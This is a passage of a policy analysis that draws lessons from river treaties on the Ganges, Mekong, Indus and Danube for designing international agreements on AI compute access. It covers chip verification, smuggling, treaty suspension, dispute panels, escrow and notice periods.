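A second dispute concerns water that seems to disappear between the two sites. According to a summary by ISAS (2022), a research institute in Singapore, *A critical review of the Ganges Water Sharing arrangement* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2019) found less water at Hardinge Bridge than India had presumably released at Farakka on 94 of 300 occasions. *India and the Ganga Waters Treaty*, which covers a later decade, found more water at the bridge than at Farakka four fifths of the time and concluded that India had largely upheld the treaty. The two counts are not far apart, but the first paper emphasises the roughly 30% of cases in which the flow fell, while the second emphasises the 80% in which it rose.

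ISAS also reports doubts about the accuracy of the data at both sites. The treaty lets India use only 200 cusecs between Farakka and the border. A 2% error in measuring a flow of 35,000 cusecs is 700 cusecs, so the teams could not reliably detect a breach. Before negotiators set a limit on training or chip losses, they should find out how small a violation their instruments can detect.

### The Mekong: watching from outside

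China has built a chain of large dams on the upper Mekong and has not joined the river commission of Cambodia, Laos, Thailand and Vietnam. Under a 2002 agreement, it sent the commission water level and rainfall data from two stations, but only in the flood season. When the lower river fell to record lows in July 2019, the downstream states could not tell how much of the shortage the dams had caused.

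Alan Basist and Claude Williams of Eyes on Earth, an American research company, tried to work out how China's dams had changed the height of the Mekong without China's help. Their study, *Monitoring the Quantity of Water Flowing Through the Upper Mekong Basin Under Natural (Unimpeded) Conditions* (2020), had US government funding. They used satellite microwave readings, which respond to surface moisture, to estimate how wet China's part of the basin had been since 1992. They then related this wetness to the river's height at Chiang Saen in Thailand, just below China, to estimate how high the river would have been without dams. They compared that estimate with the gauge readings.

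In 2019, the upper basin was about as wet as usual or wetter, yet the river at Chiang Saen was very low during the wet season. Basist and Williams concluded that China's dams had held back much of the water.

The Mekong commission's secretariat disagreed. It attributed the drought mainly to a late and short monsoon and to El Niño, and said that blaming the dams would take more evidence. Chinese officials said that China's Yunnan province had suffered drought too, and Chinese researchers argued that the reservoirs ease droughts by releasing stored water in the dry season. The study also relied on a single gauge near the border, so it could not separate the effects of dams and poor rain on the shortage hundreds of kilometres downstream. China's reservoir records could have settled much of the dispute, but China did not publish them.

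In December 2020 Eyes on Earth and the Stimson Center, an American think tank, launched the Mekong Dam Monitor, which uses a more direct method. Analysts take the outline of the water in each reservoir from satellite images, match it to an elevation map of the valley to get the water level, and use that level to estimate the volume. The method doesn't depend on a model of how the river would behave without dams, and anyone can see the results online.

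In autumn 2020 China agreed to share data from its two stations all year round. The criticism after the 2020 study probably contributed, although China never said so. In January 2021 the Monitor reported a sharp fall in the flow from the Jinghong dam. A day later China notified its neighbours that it was cutting the flow by nearly half for work on power lines, but the river had begun to fall several days earlier.

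Outside observation has made it harder for China to deny what its dams are doing, but China still decides when to fill and empty its reservoirs without giving the downstream states a say. Satellites also detect a release only after it has begun, but a fisherman in Thailand needs the warning beforehand.

### Checking a balance

Apart from evaporation and seepage, the change in a reservoir's storage equals inflow minus outflow. If 1,000 cubic metres a second flow in and 700 flow out, the reservoir gains about 26 million cubic metres a day. River monitoring depends on this relationship, because an observer who knows two of the three quantities can calculate the third.

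Chips can be counted in the same way:

chips delivered − chips retired = chips present.

Suppose a recipient has received 35,000 chips, reports that it has retired none, and has secretly sold 2% of them, or 700. An inspector can probably detect this without counting every chip. If the inspector picks 150 serial numbers at random from the delivery list and asks to see those chips, each has a 98% chance of being present. The chance that all 150 are present is 0.98<sup>150</sup>, or about 5%, so the inspector has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

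The size of the stock hardly matters. Checking 150 chips would work almost as well on a stock of 350,000, as long as 2% were missing. But if the recipient had sold only 70 of 35,000 chips (0.2%), the same check would find a gap only 26% of the time, and the inspector would need to check about 1,500 chips to reach 95%.

Whether 2% is a tolerable loss depends on what the missing chips could do. At the efficiency Scher and colleagues assume, 700 H100s could reach the level of training their draft bans in about 17 days, and the chips approved for the Gulf are faster.

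A recipient could also sell working chips and report them as broken, so inspectors should see retired chips destroyed or returned. A high reported failure rate would be a warning, since one American supercomputing centre replaced fewer than 1% of its chips a year. Inspectors must also choose which chips to check, at short notice, and be able to tell real chips from fakes.

American prosecutors have described an attempt to fool inspectors in this way. In March 2026 they charged three people linked to the server maker Supermicro, including a co-founder, with diverting servers containing Nvidia chips to China through a company in Southeast Asia. According to the indictment, the group filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replica servers to show auditors, and used a hair dryer to move serial-number labels onto them. A check of 150 labels would have found nothing wrong. Inspectors can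 detect replicas by sending each chip a random number to sign with a secret key stored in its hardware, because a replica cannot produce the signature.

### How large is chip smuggling?

Nobody has a reliable total for the advanced chips smuggled into China. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024. Their central estimate was 140,000, four times G42's allowance of November 2025. The range is wide because they relied on press reports, court records and online sales listings.

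Other evidence points to a large trade. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months, despite American controls. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth. Prosecutors valued the servers in the Supermicro case at about $2.5 billion, but said that only part of that total had demonstrably reached China.

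Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence that AI chips were being diverted. The later criminal cases make that claim hard to defend, although they cannot show what share of exported chips is diverted. Smugglers mostly seem to have worked through trading companies and small data centres, which suppliers have few chances to inspect. A large campus run by a known company is easier to check, so the smuggling figures probably overstate the risk that chips would leave such a site. They are little help in judging the other risk, that someone forbidden to own the chips uses them remotely.

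### The tools for checking compute

| Tool | What it can show | What it misses | Use in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who should have each chip | Unreported resale, and chips sold before it began | Sellers keep records, but no international registry exists |
| Location check in the chip | Roughly where a chip is | Who is using it, and chips that never connect | Nvidia has developed optional software |
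| Data-centre inspection | Number of chips, power use, physical security | What the chips compute between visits | American officials check some buyers; no state inspects another's AI training |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | Who rents large amounts of compute | False identities, and runs split between providers | Companies screen customers, with no common international standard |
| Proof of a training run | Whether a declared run matches its description | Runs that nobody declared | Research only |

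Location checks rely on the speed of light. A signal in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that responds to a server within five milliseconds must be within 500 kilometres of it, because the signal travels both ways. China is more than 2,000 kilometres from Abu Dhabi, so a chip there would need at least 20 milliseconds to respond to a server in the Emirates. A smuggler can delay the response to make a chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem closer without copying its secret key.

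Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built such software, which customers could choose to install. American law did not require it at the time. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require location checks on exported advanced chips within six months of becoming law, and would require exporters to report diverted chips. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also recommended exploring such checks. Reuters also reported that American officials had hidden tracking devices in some shipments they considered likely to reach China.

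Inspection can start from outside, as it did on the Mekong. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates the size of large AI data centres from satellite images and building permits, partly by counting the cooling equipment. Power and cooling show roughly how many chips a site can run, but not what the chips are doing.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes power meters and network monitors that data center operators could add to existing chips and that would reveal tampering. The readings could help an inspector distinguish training a large model from answering users' requests, because training usually needs heavier traffic between many chips. The board notes that these instruments cannot measure the computation itself.

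Cloud providers can see more of what their customers do than a foreign government can. The board describes a system in which a developer would notify its government or an international body before a large training run, and the provider would confirm the notification before granting access. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American providers to verify the identities of foreign customers and report those customers' large training runs. A developer could avoid such checks by renting computing power in a country without them. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia, each carrying 15 hard drives of data, to train models in a data centre that used Nvidia chips.

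**Proof of a training run** works much like the check of 150 chips. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes that a developer save copies of the model at regular points during training and record the data and settings used between them. A verifier picks some of these intervals at random, repeats the training and compares the results. This takes far less computing power than repeating the whole run. But the verifier needs access to the data and saved models, which developers guard closely, and different chips can give slightly different results for the same calculation.

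The same functions could eventually be built into the chips themselves. According to the Scientific Advisory Board, experts disagree about whether this would work between rival states. The most optimistic experts estimated that reaching production at scale would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought it was impossible. States that wanted an agreement soon would have to begin with reports, audits and records that are hard to falsify.

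Scher and colleagues propose locating existing chips by combining many imperfect sources: sales records, mandatory reports, power consumption, intelligence, short-notice inspections and whistleblowers. A recipient hiding a data centre would have to evade all of these checks at once. Whistleblowers may matter most for verifying promises about research, because a few people working on ordinary computers leave little for a meter to detect.

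### Where the chips are, and what they made

Some commitments leave physical evidence. Chips have serial numbers, need electricity and sit in buildings that satellites can photograph. A supplier with delivery records, location checks and occasional visits could be fairly confident that most exported chips were where they should be.

Checking that a recipient tested a model properly is much harder. Confidential computing, a feature of recent chips, can partly help. The two sides agree on a testing program, the recipient provides the model, and the supplier provides the questions. The program reports only the score, so neither side sees the other's secrets. The Scientific Advisory Board warns, however, that this protection may not hold against a determined state.

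Such a check would show that the agreed test took place and what the model scored. A good score would not necessarily mean that the model is safe, and the board says that even developers struggle to verify many properties of their own models. Each side can therefore verify more easily that a model was tested than that it is safe.

Model weights are even harder to account for than chips, because a thief can copy them without changing the inventory. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would take up about 2.8 terabytes at one byte each, so the 80 terabytes that the four engineers carried to Malaysia would have been enough for 28 copies. An inspector can confirm that few people have access to the weights, that the network limits how much data can leave, and that someone reads the access logs, but these checks don't prove that the weights are still secret.

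Negotiators can write commitments around things an inspector can see. A promise to "keep model weights secure" invites the same argument as Mexico's promise to deliver water in a drought. Both sides can more easily check a promise to limit access to a named list of staff, send the logs to an auditor every month, and let a team test security twice a year by trying to break in. But a recipient could meet all of these requirements and still lose the weights.

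### Who checks the supplier?

Most of these tools let a supplier monitor a recipient, but a compute agreement also needs ways for the recipient to monitor the supplier. On the Indus and the Ganges, the main need is for the downstream state to know what the upstream state is doing with the water.

A recipient can easily count the chips it receives, but it cannot easily tell why a delivery is late. A supplier might blame a global shortage, as an upstream state might blame a drought, and only the supplier's order books would show whether other buyers waited as long. If the recipient has a right to a percentage of capacity, it also needs to know the total, just as Bangladesh needs the flow figure for India's canal. An independent auditor could inspect the supplier's production and delivery records and report only whether the recipient got its share. The Gulf approvals included reporting requirements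 for the buyers, which the United States never published, but are not known to have required the American side to explain slow deliveries.

With remote access, the recipient depends on the supplier's meter. But the recipient can run a standard calculation at random times and measure how long it takes, which would reveal slower or fewer chips. For a finished model, it can ask the same set of questions every day. A sudden fall in the scores would suggest the supplier had replaced or restricted the model, although it would not show why.

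Recipients may also distrust the monitoring tools. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips had hidden features for tracking them or shutting them down, citing American lawmakers' calls for location checks. Nvidia denied that they did. The suspicion is reasonable in principle, because a supplier that can update a chip's software to make the chip report its location might also be able to update it to shut the chip down. The Scientific Advisory Board recommends that several states jointly audit the hardware and software for back doors. It also suggests neutral data centres that the parties would build and guard together.

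One weakness of joint control is that either party can withdraw its staff. India and Bangladesh each have engineers at the other's measuring site under a treaty. Outlook India's *India-Bangladesh Ganga Water Treaty 2026* reported on 7 December that India had not answered four letters from Bangladesh asking for talks on what should follow the treaty. If the teams go home, Bangladesh will still have its gauge at Hardinge Bridge. Likewise, a recipient of compute should keep some means of measurement that works without the supplier's permission, and a supplier should keep one for its exported chips that works without the recipient's permission.

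## What happens when one side suspends the agreement?

When India suspended the Indus Waters Treaty in April 2025, it declared that it no longer had to perform any of its obligations, including those on sharing river data. An international court ruled on 31 August 2026 that the treaty was still fully in force, but India rejected the ruling. The case is the closest available test of what a written agreement does for the weaker side when the state that controls the supply wants to leave.

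### A treaty without an exit

The 1960 division gave Pakistan roughly 80% of the basin's water, according to *You Cannot Put a River in Abeyance* (King's Global Affairs, 2026). India may build hydroelectric plants on the three western rivers before they reach Pakistan, but only run-of-river plants, which use the river's flow and store little water. The main recent disputes concern the design of these plants, because a larger reservoir or lower gates would let India hold water back when Pakistani farmers need it, or release it suddenly.

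Article IX of the treaty lays down how the two states handle a disagreement:

1. The Permanent Indus Commission tries to settle it.
2. If they fail and the question is technical, such as the size of a spillway, it goes to a neutral expert, who is a highly qualified engineer.
3. Other disputes go to the two governments. Either one can demand a court of arbitration if it thinks negotiation will fail, or if the other is still stalling a month after receiving an invitation to talk.

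A full Court of Arbitration has seven members. In a case over India's Kishenganga dam, India and Pakistan each named two, and the UN Secretary-General, the Lord Chief Justice of England and the rector of Imperial College London chose the other three, according to the court's *Order on the Interim Measures Application of Pakistan Dated June 6, 2011* (2011). India took part throughout the case. In 2013 the court allowed India to divert the river to generate power but required it to leave a minimum flow for Pakistan.

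The treaty makes a court's awards final and binding. No clause lets either state leave or suspend the treaty, which stays in force under Article XII until both governments ratify a new treaty ending it. This protects the downstream state on paper, but it also means an aggrieved government can't take a limited step alone, such as partly reducing what it owes.

### India's abeyance

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India accused Pakistan of backing the attack, which Pakistan denies. The next day India suspended the Indus Waters Treaty, saying it would hold the treaty "in abeyance" until Pakistan "credibly and irrevocably" gave up supporting cross-border terrorism.

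India's formal letter, reproduced in the Court of Arbitration's *Supplemental Award on the Competence of the Court* (2025), also cited population change, the need for clean energy, and Pakistan's alleged refusal to renegotiate the treaty. India had been asking for changes since before the Pahalgam attack, and Pakistan concluded that India was using the attack to force a renegotiation. On 8 May Pakistan replied that "abeyance" had no meaning in treaty law and invited India to bring its complaints under Article IX. A month later, it had received no answer.

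India has since stopped sharing the water data the treaty requires, according to Bhutta (2026) in *Hague court upends India's IWT move*. *Indus Water Treaty Suspended Over Pakistan Terrorism* (2026) reports that India has also defended two projects Pakistan objects to, a tunnel linking the Chenab to the Beas and the flushing of silt from the Salal dam. Pakistan told the court that the Chenab's flow swung sharply twice in May and early June 2025, almost certainly because India had emptied and refilled the reservoir at its Baglihar plant.

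India cannot do much more than that yet. By Pakistan's figures, the plant's permitted working storage is 37.5 million cubic metres, which a river carrying 1,000 cubic metres a second would fill in about ten hours. Emptying it at the wrong moment can hurt farmers downstream, but India cannot use it to dry out the river. In *India rejects Hague ruling on Indus waters*, Krishnan (2026) quotes the Indian analyst Uttam Kumar Sinha as saying that India "cannot simply 'turn off' the western rivers". Large storage and diversion works would take years or decades to build.

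Pakistan has kept most of its water mainly because of the mountains and the lack of Indian dams. A state that rents computing time has no such protection, so a suspension could probably do it more harm than the Indus case suggests.

### The award of August 2026

Pakistan began an arbitration over the Kishenganga and Ratle plants in August 2016, so a court was already sitting when India announced the abeyance. The court, chaired by the American law professor Sean Murphy, has five members instead of seven because India appointed none. Newspapers often attribute its rulings to the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, which only provides the secretariat.

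The court first had to decide whether it still had authority after the abeyance. In June 2025 it ruled that it did, relying partly on a 1972 case that India had lost to Pakistan. In that case the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations' main court, ruled that a state cannot escape a treaty's dispute procedure by announcing that it has suspended the treaty, because one purpose of the procedure may be to test whether the suspension is valid.

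Pakistan asked in March 2026 for a ruling on the treaty itself. The court held a three-day hearing in April, and India did not respond to its invitation, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Concludes Its Hearing* (2026). The court therefore reconstructed India's arguments from its letters and public statements. ThePrint's *Indus Waters Treaty & Hague ruling* (2026) describes how the judges unanimously dealt with each argument.

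India argued that suspension was its sovereign right. The court replied that no rule lets a state suspend a treaty on the basis of sovereignty, because every state must keep the agreements it makes.

The next argument was that Pakistan had broken the treaty first. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) lets a state suspend or end a two-party treaty if the other side commits a material breach, which means rejecting the treaty outright or violating a provision essential to its purpose. Neither India nor Pakistan has ratified the convention, but courts treat this rule as largely customary law. The judges considered three alleged breaches:

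- Pakistan had declined to renegotiate. The treaty creates no duty to renegotiate, and the letters showed that Pakistan had been willing to talk.
- Pakistan had obstructed Indian dams with objections and lawsuits. The treaty gave it the right to do both.
- Pakistan had sponsored terrorism. Even if this was true, it would not breach a treaty that deals only with the use of the rivers.

The court also found no evidence that terrorism had stopped India from building plants, since India had built many. But India submitted no evidence on the point, and it might have made a stronger case about delays and security costs if it had taken part.

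Article 62 of the convention lets a state invoke changed circumstances only if the change was unforeseen, the old circumstances were an essential basis of its consent, and the change radically transforms its remaining obligations. India had cited population, energy needs, better dam technology, terrorism and climate change. The court held that none of these met the test.

The judges then considered whether armed conflict could excuse the suspension. India and Pakistan had exchanged strikes from 6 to 10 May 2025, but the court found that no armed conflict existed at the time of the ruling and that a treaty of this kind would remain in force during one anyway. The Indus treaty had done so several times since 1960.

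The last possibility was a countermeasure, a temporary breach that one state uses to press another to stop acting unlawfully. The court held that the abeyance did not qualify because it would impair India's human rights obligations, prevent India from resuming compliance with the treaty, and disable the procedure for settling disputes.

### Why India rejects the court

India objected to the court long before Pahalgam. In October 2016, weeks after Pakistan asked for arbitration, India asked the World Bank to appoint a neutral expert to examine much the same questions. The Bank, which had a role in both appointments, paused them in December 2016 and resumed in 2022, when it appointed the chairman of the court and a neutral expert, Michel Lino. India argues that the treaty does not permit two proceedings on the same issues and that only the neutral expert's is legitimate.

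India's complaint about the court has some substance. According to Mondaq's *Indus Waters Treaty Arbitration*, the World Bank paused both appointments because it faced competing requests on the same issues, and it says the treaty gives it no power to rank them. But the treaty lets each court decide its own competence, and in July 2023 this one unanimously rejected India's objections. India's dispute with the court also does not explain why it put the treaty in abeyance. In June 2025 India said it was "no longer bound to perform any of its obligations under the Treaty", according to ISAS (2025), which would include its obligations to a neutral expert.

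India has also rejected all the court's later rulings, including an August 2025 award on the treaty's general interpretation and a May 2026 award on how much water a plant may store for daily operation. After the August 2026 award, the foreign ministry said that the court's pronouncements would have "no effect on India's actions" on its projects, The Wire reported. India's position was unchanged on 20 November 2026, when a Pakistani minister was visiting Delhi (Bishnu J, 2026, *India says no change in Indus Waters Treaty position*).

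No international body can make India comply. Ayesha Siddiqa, a Pakistani political scientist, told Krishnan that the ruling gave Pakistan "a moral edge" but that the court could not enforce it. Ajay Bisaria, a former Indian envoy to Pakistan, expects India not to revive the treaty in its present form. *Beyond abeyance* (Ali, 2026) describes the treaty as legally in force but working less and less.

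### Safety has to be part of the agreement

The ruling on terrorism matters for any supplier that wants to use access as leverage over AI safety. Suppose the United States signed a treaty with the UAE that covered only the number of chips, their price and Emirati investment. If an Emirati company then trained a dangerous model without testing it, the United States could not treat that as a breach of the treaty, however serious the danger. The ICJ held similarly in 1997 that only a breach of the treaty itself is a ground for ending it under treaty law. Other wrongs may justify countermeasures, which must be proportionate and reversible.

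A supplier that wants to be able to suspend access over a safety breach needs to write the safety commitments into the access agreement and state that they are essential to its purpose. A separate declaration on AI safety, even one signed the same day, would be a weaker basis for suspension. The agreement should also list the breaches that permit suspension, so that a late report does not have the same consequences as the theft of a model.

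Recipients would also benefit from a list of permitted grounds for suspension, because it could exclude grievances unrelated to AI, such as oil prices or a vote at the United Nations. The list would matter only if the supplier had promised to supply computing power. The UAE's current access to chips depends on an American regulation, which the United States can change without breaking any promise to deliver.

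### Concrete and other things that are hard to undo

Alongside its August 2026 award, the court ordered India not to pour concrete in parts of the Ratle dam until 90 days after the neutral expert rules on the design. The order covers the dam wall above a set level and the turbine intake. The expert's decision is due in July 2027. India's schedule would have finished most of this concrete before then, and removing reinforced concrete later would be extremely difficult and costly. India must also report changes to its schedule. The court refused two other measures that Pakistan had requested.

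The earlier court had made a similar distinction in the Kishenganga case in 2011. It let India continue building the tunnel and powerhouse, and stopped only certain parts of the dam on the riverbed that could have prejudiced its final ruling.

In a dispute over compute, both sides could take steps that a later ruling could not reverse:

| Step during a dispute | Who could take it | Could a later ruling undo it? |
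|---|---|---|
| Handing over model weights | Supplier | No |
| Copying weights out of a hosted data centre | Recipient | No |
| Deleting the recipient's models and data | Supplier | No, unless the recipient has a copy |
| Shipping more chips | Supplier | Only if the recipient returns them |
| Selling the recipient's reserved computing time to others | Supplier | No, but money can pay for a substitute |
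| Pausing access to a finished model | Supplier | Mostly, apart from the time lost |

A freeze would stop the first four steps as soon as either state lodged a formal complaint. It would work best on the transfer of model weights, because the supplier holds them and has its own reasons to wait. A freeze is weaker when it depends on the cooperation of the state it restrains. The court can order India to stop construction, for example, but cannot physically prevent it from building. A recipient that fears losing its models should keep its own copies instead of relying on an order against deletion.

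A supplier could also abuse a freeze by making a flimsy complaint to hold back chips that lose value every month. The Indus treaty has a useful rule against this. A court can impose interim measures only for the time it needs to reach its award, and it cannot extend them if the state that requested them caused the delay by withholding information.

### Two wrongs on the Danube

The Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros case, which the ICJ decided in 1997, shows how a suspension can provoke a worse response. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a joint system of dams on the Danube, with the main works at Gabčíkovo, in what is now Slovakia, and Nagymaros, in Hungary. Hungary stopped work in 1989 after protests about environmental damage and later abandoned Nagymaros. Czechoslovakia, which had nearly finished its part, built a new diversion on its own territory. When it began operating the diversion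 in October 1992, it took 80 to 90% of the Danube's water away from the stretch along the border.

The court held that both states had acted unlawfully. Hungary's environmental fears were serious, but it had not shown a grave and imminent danger, and it had other ways to respond to the risks. Czechoslovakia was entitled to build the diversion but not to operate it, because taking most of a shared river was out of proportion to Hungary's breach.

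Hungary had also given six days' notice in May 1992 that it was ending the treaty. The court found that this had no legal effect and that the treaty was still in force, and told the two sides to negotiate. Slovakia still runs Gabčíkovo, and Hungary never built the dam at Nagymaros.

A supplier that cuts off a recipient because a model might help someone build a weapon would be in a position like Hungary's. The danger could be real, but the supplier might be unable to show that it was imminent or that no milder measure would work. An agreement could set a lower standard of proof for emergencies and limit how long an emergency suspension lasts. It could also adopt the court's distinction between preparing a response and carrying it out. The supplier could then at any time build the means to shut off access, but use them only under the agreed procedure.

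### Reducing access in steps

A supplier that can only continue or cut off access will tend to overlook small breaches and overreact to large ones. A schedule of partial reductions avoids this, but only if the recipient loses more from each reduction than it gains by breaking its promise.

Suppose, as in the earlier model of a repeated bargain, that access is worth 10 a year to the recipient. If it saves 0.5 a year by skipping a security test, cutting its computing time by more than 5% for as long as the lapse continues makes skipping the test a loss. If auditors catch only half of such lapses, the cut has to exceed 10%. A recipient that drops all its safety work saves 4 a year, so a cut of less than 40% would leave it better off than if it had complied.

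The supplier can make these reductions itself, without waiting for a court, if the chips are on its own territory. If it has exported the chips, it can only slow new deliveries.

A schedule does less to restrain the supplier. A government as angry as India's was in April 2025 could skip to the last step. Other states would see that it had broken the schedule, but India's conduct since the award suggests this is a weak deterrent.

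### Notice that the recipient can use

The Vienna Convention normally requires at least three months' notice before a state ends or suspends a treaty, except in cases of special urgency. India's letter of 24 April 2025 put the Indus Waters Treaty in abeyance immediately. In June 2026 Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to cut off its foreign users.

A compute agreement could require ninety days' notice before the supplier suspends access over an ordinary breach, giving the recipient time to move its data, find another provider, or correct the breach. In an emergency the supplier could suspend access at once, but the agreement could adopt the thirty-day limit that the Atlantic Council proposed for American orders. Access would then resume after thirty days unless an independent panel found that the danger continued.

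A supplier that ignores the rest of the agreement will also ignore the notice period, so the recipient should hold a reserve of computing time that lasts as long as the notice period. For example, it could keep three months' worth in a data centre that the supplier does not control. Renting 10,000 H100 chips for three months costs about $72 million at the September 2026 price of $3.28 per chip per hour. The reserve would keep hospitals and ministries running while they moved to another supplier, but it would not help a company in the middle of training a frontier model.

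### A panel that can decide quickly

If the supplier alone decides whether the recipient has broken a safety commitment, it can claim a breach whenever it wants to leave. A third party should certify breaches, and the Indus dispute shows several problems to avoid when choosing one.

A process for settling compute disputes would first need to be fast. Pakistan filed its request under the Indus Waters Treaty in August 2016, and the neutral expert's final decision is due almost eleven years later, which is longer than Google kept its P100 chips in service. A panel on compute would need to issue a provisional ruling within weeks, and both states would have to agree in advance that it could rule even if one of them did not appear.

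The states should also name the arbitration court's members when they sign the agreement. The Indus treaty provided for a standing panel of people who could serve as umpires, but India and Pakistan did not maintain it, which left the choice to outsiders. In the Kishenganga case, both governments confirmed in writing that the members had been validly appointed. India never accepted the current court and has cited the way the World Bank set it up as a reason to ignore every ruling. A Mondaq article recommends that treaties with both an expert and a court specify which goes first and how far its findings bind the other.

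India could have rejected a ruling even from a fast panel with undisputed members. A panel's finding has more effect if it triggers action by someone other than the losing state. For example, other chip-producing states could agree not to join a cut-off that the panel found unjustified. This would help less than an asset that a third party already holds, because the United States could still use its export rules to block many chips made with American technology.

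### Money and computing time in escrow

In escrow, a third party holds something valuable and releases it when agreed conditions are met. A supplier could deposit money with a bank, which would pay it to the recipient if the panel found that the supplier had cut off access without a valid ground. The panel's order would go to the bank, so the supplier could not stop the payment by refusing to recognise the panel.

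The deposit should at least match what the supplier could gain by breaking its promise. Between December 2025 and September 2026, H100 rents rose by about $1.18 an hour. A supplier that had reserved 10,000 H100s for a recipient at the old price could have earned about $103 million more a year by renting them to someone else. A deposit above that amount would remove this incentive and cover the recipient's extra cost of renting elsewhere.

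A recipient can also make a deposit. In the model, a rival's offer worth 6 a year made compliance impossible. Suppose a recipient with such an offer has deposited 5, which it would lose in the year after a breach. If it gives next year's losses a weight of 0.9, losing the deposit is worth 4.5 today, more than the 4 it would gain by cheating. A deposit could matter most when the supplier has already handed over weights or chips, since it then has little else to withhold.

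Escrow has worked between hostile governments. In the Algiers Accords of 1981, which ended the hostage crisis at the American embassy in Tehran, Iran and the United States put $1 billion of Iran's money into an account at a Dutch bank, with Algeria's central bank as escrow agent. A tribunal in The Hague decided claims, and American claimants received more than $2 billion from the account. Iran had agreed to top up the account whenever it fell below $500 million, but stopped doing so in the 1990s. A compute agreement should therefore require the full deposit at the start.

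Where the supplier's deposit is held matters as much as its size, because a government can freeze money held in its own country. In 2021 the United States froze about $7 billion that Afghanistan's central bank held in New York. A recipient would therefore want the deposit in a third country, and preferably in a currency other than the dollar, because American sanctions can reach most banks that handle dollars.

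Computing time is harder to hold in escrow than money. The two states could pay a neutral country to run a reserve of chips that the recipient would receive after a wrongful cut-off. But the chips would lose value while in reserve, and many would still fall under American export rules. The reserve could instead run a copy of the supplier's model and answer the recipient's requests without sharing the weights. This would preserve the recipient's service but add another site from which the weights could be stolen.

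A deposit held in escrow cannot stop a government that is willing to lose it. India suspended the Indus Waters Treaty the day after the murder of 26 people, and a financial penalty would probably not have changed its decision. But an escrow clause could have given Pakistan money to build its own reservoirs.

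## How can the terms change without the agreement collapsing?

An agreement that lasts for decades needs some way to revise its terms, because rivers shrink, cities grow and dam debts are paid off. The Indus Waters Treaty provides almost no way to do this, and even before the attack at Pahalgam, India was complaining that Pakistan would not renegotiate it. Other river states have planned for change in four ways. The Ganges treaty ends on a fixed date. The Columbia treaty has no end date, but a state that wants to leave must give ten years' notice, and one clause changed automatically after sixty years. Brazil and Paraguay agreed to review the financial annex of their Itaipu treaty after fifty years. The United States and Mexico revise their 1944 treaty through small supplementary agreements. On three of these four rivers, important terms expire in December 2026.

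### The Ganges: a fixed end

The 1996 treaty between India and Bangladesh, *Sharing of the Ganga/Ganges Waters at Farakka*, divides the water that reaches India's Farakka barrage in each ten-day period from 1 January to 31 May. Each country gets half of any flow up to 70,000 cusecs. Between 70,000 and 75,000, Bangladesh gets 35,000 and India gets the rest. Above 75,000, India gets 40,000 and Bangladesh gets the rest. In the driest weeks, from 11 March to 10 May, the two countries also alternate in receiving a guaranteed 35,000 cusecs, for three ten-day periods each.

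The percentage shares still work when the river shrinks, but the fixed quantities do not. Suppose 55,000 cusecs arrive throughout April. An equal split would give each country 27,500. Under the guarantee, Bangladesh gets 35,000 for ten days and 20,000 for the next ten, while India gets the reverse. Rahman and colleagues argue that this alternation causes frequent spells of very low flow, and they recommend dropping the guarantee. They also found that Bangladesh did not receive its guaranteed share in 65% of the critical periods between 1997 and 2016.

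The negotiators used average flows from 1949 to 1988, when the lowest ten-day average at Farakka was 60,992 cusecs. In April 1997, four months after the signing, the flow fell below the treaty's minimum and Bangladesh asked for a review, according to Wolf and Newton's *Case Study of Transboundary Dispute Resolution*. South Asian Voices, an online magazine linked to the Stimson Center, proposes replacing the fixed averages with a rolling baseline that the two countries would update as the river changes.

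Bangladesh had better protection under a 1977 agreement, in which India promised it at least 80% of its scheduled share, however little water arrived. The scheduled share for the last ten days of April was 34,500 cusecs, so Bangladesh was guaranteed 27,600. The 1996 treaty left out that guarantee and only requires the two governments to consult immediately if the flow drops below 50,000 cusecs. Water experts consider the missing guarantee one of the treaty's faults, according to the Bangladeshi newspaper The Financial Express, and Bangladesh wants it restored.

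Either government can ask for a review of the treaty every five years, or sooner. If a review ends without agreement, India must still release at least 90% of Bangladesh's share until the two agree on new flows. This rule applies only "for the period of this Treaty", which is thirty years. The treaty can then be renewed by mutual consent, but it has no provision for what happens if one side does not consent.

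Bangladesh has been through gaps between agreements before. In April 1975 it agreed to a trial run of the Farakka canal until the end of May. India then kept diverting water through the next dry season at the canal's full capacity of 40,000 cusecs, without a new agreement. Tributaries dried up in Bangladesh and salt water moved in along the coast. Bangladesh took its complaint to the UN General Assembly, and the two countries signed an agreement in 1977. A memorandum signed in 1985 lapsed in 1988, and for the next eight years India released only part of the flow, with no minimum and no provision for drought.

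### December 2026

The Ganges treaty between India and Bangladesh was due to expire on 12 December, but by 6 December the two governments had neither decided on renewal nor begun formal talks, according to The New Indian Express' *Bangladesh 'eager' for India talks as Ganges treaty nears expiry* (2026). India wants to negotiate through the countries' Joint Rivers Commission, while Bangladesh says the commission cannot decide a legally binding pact. Analysts told bdnews24 that an interim memorandum was more realistic than a new treaty.

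*Delhi corners Dhaka with water diplomacy* (Choubey, 2026) cites unnamed Indian officials who said their government planned to let the treaty lapse, temporarily keep releasing the same share of water as a gesture of goodwill, and ask for better terms. One official said India needed at least 5,000 cusecs more in the dry season to flush sediment out of Kolkata's port and keep salt water off farmland.

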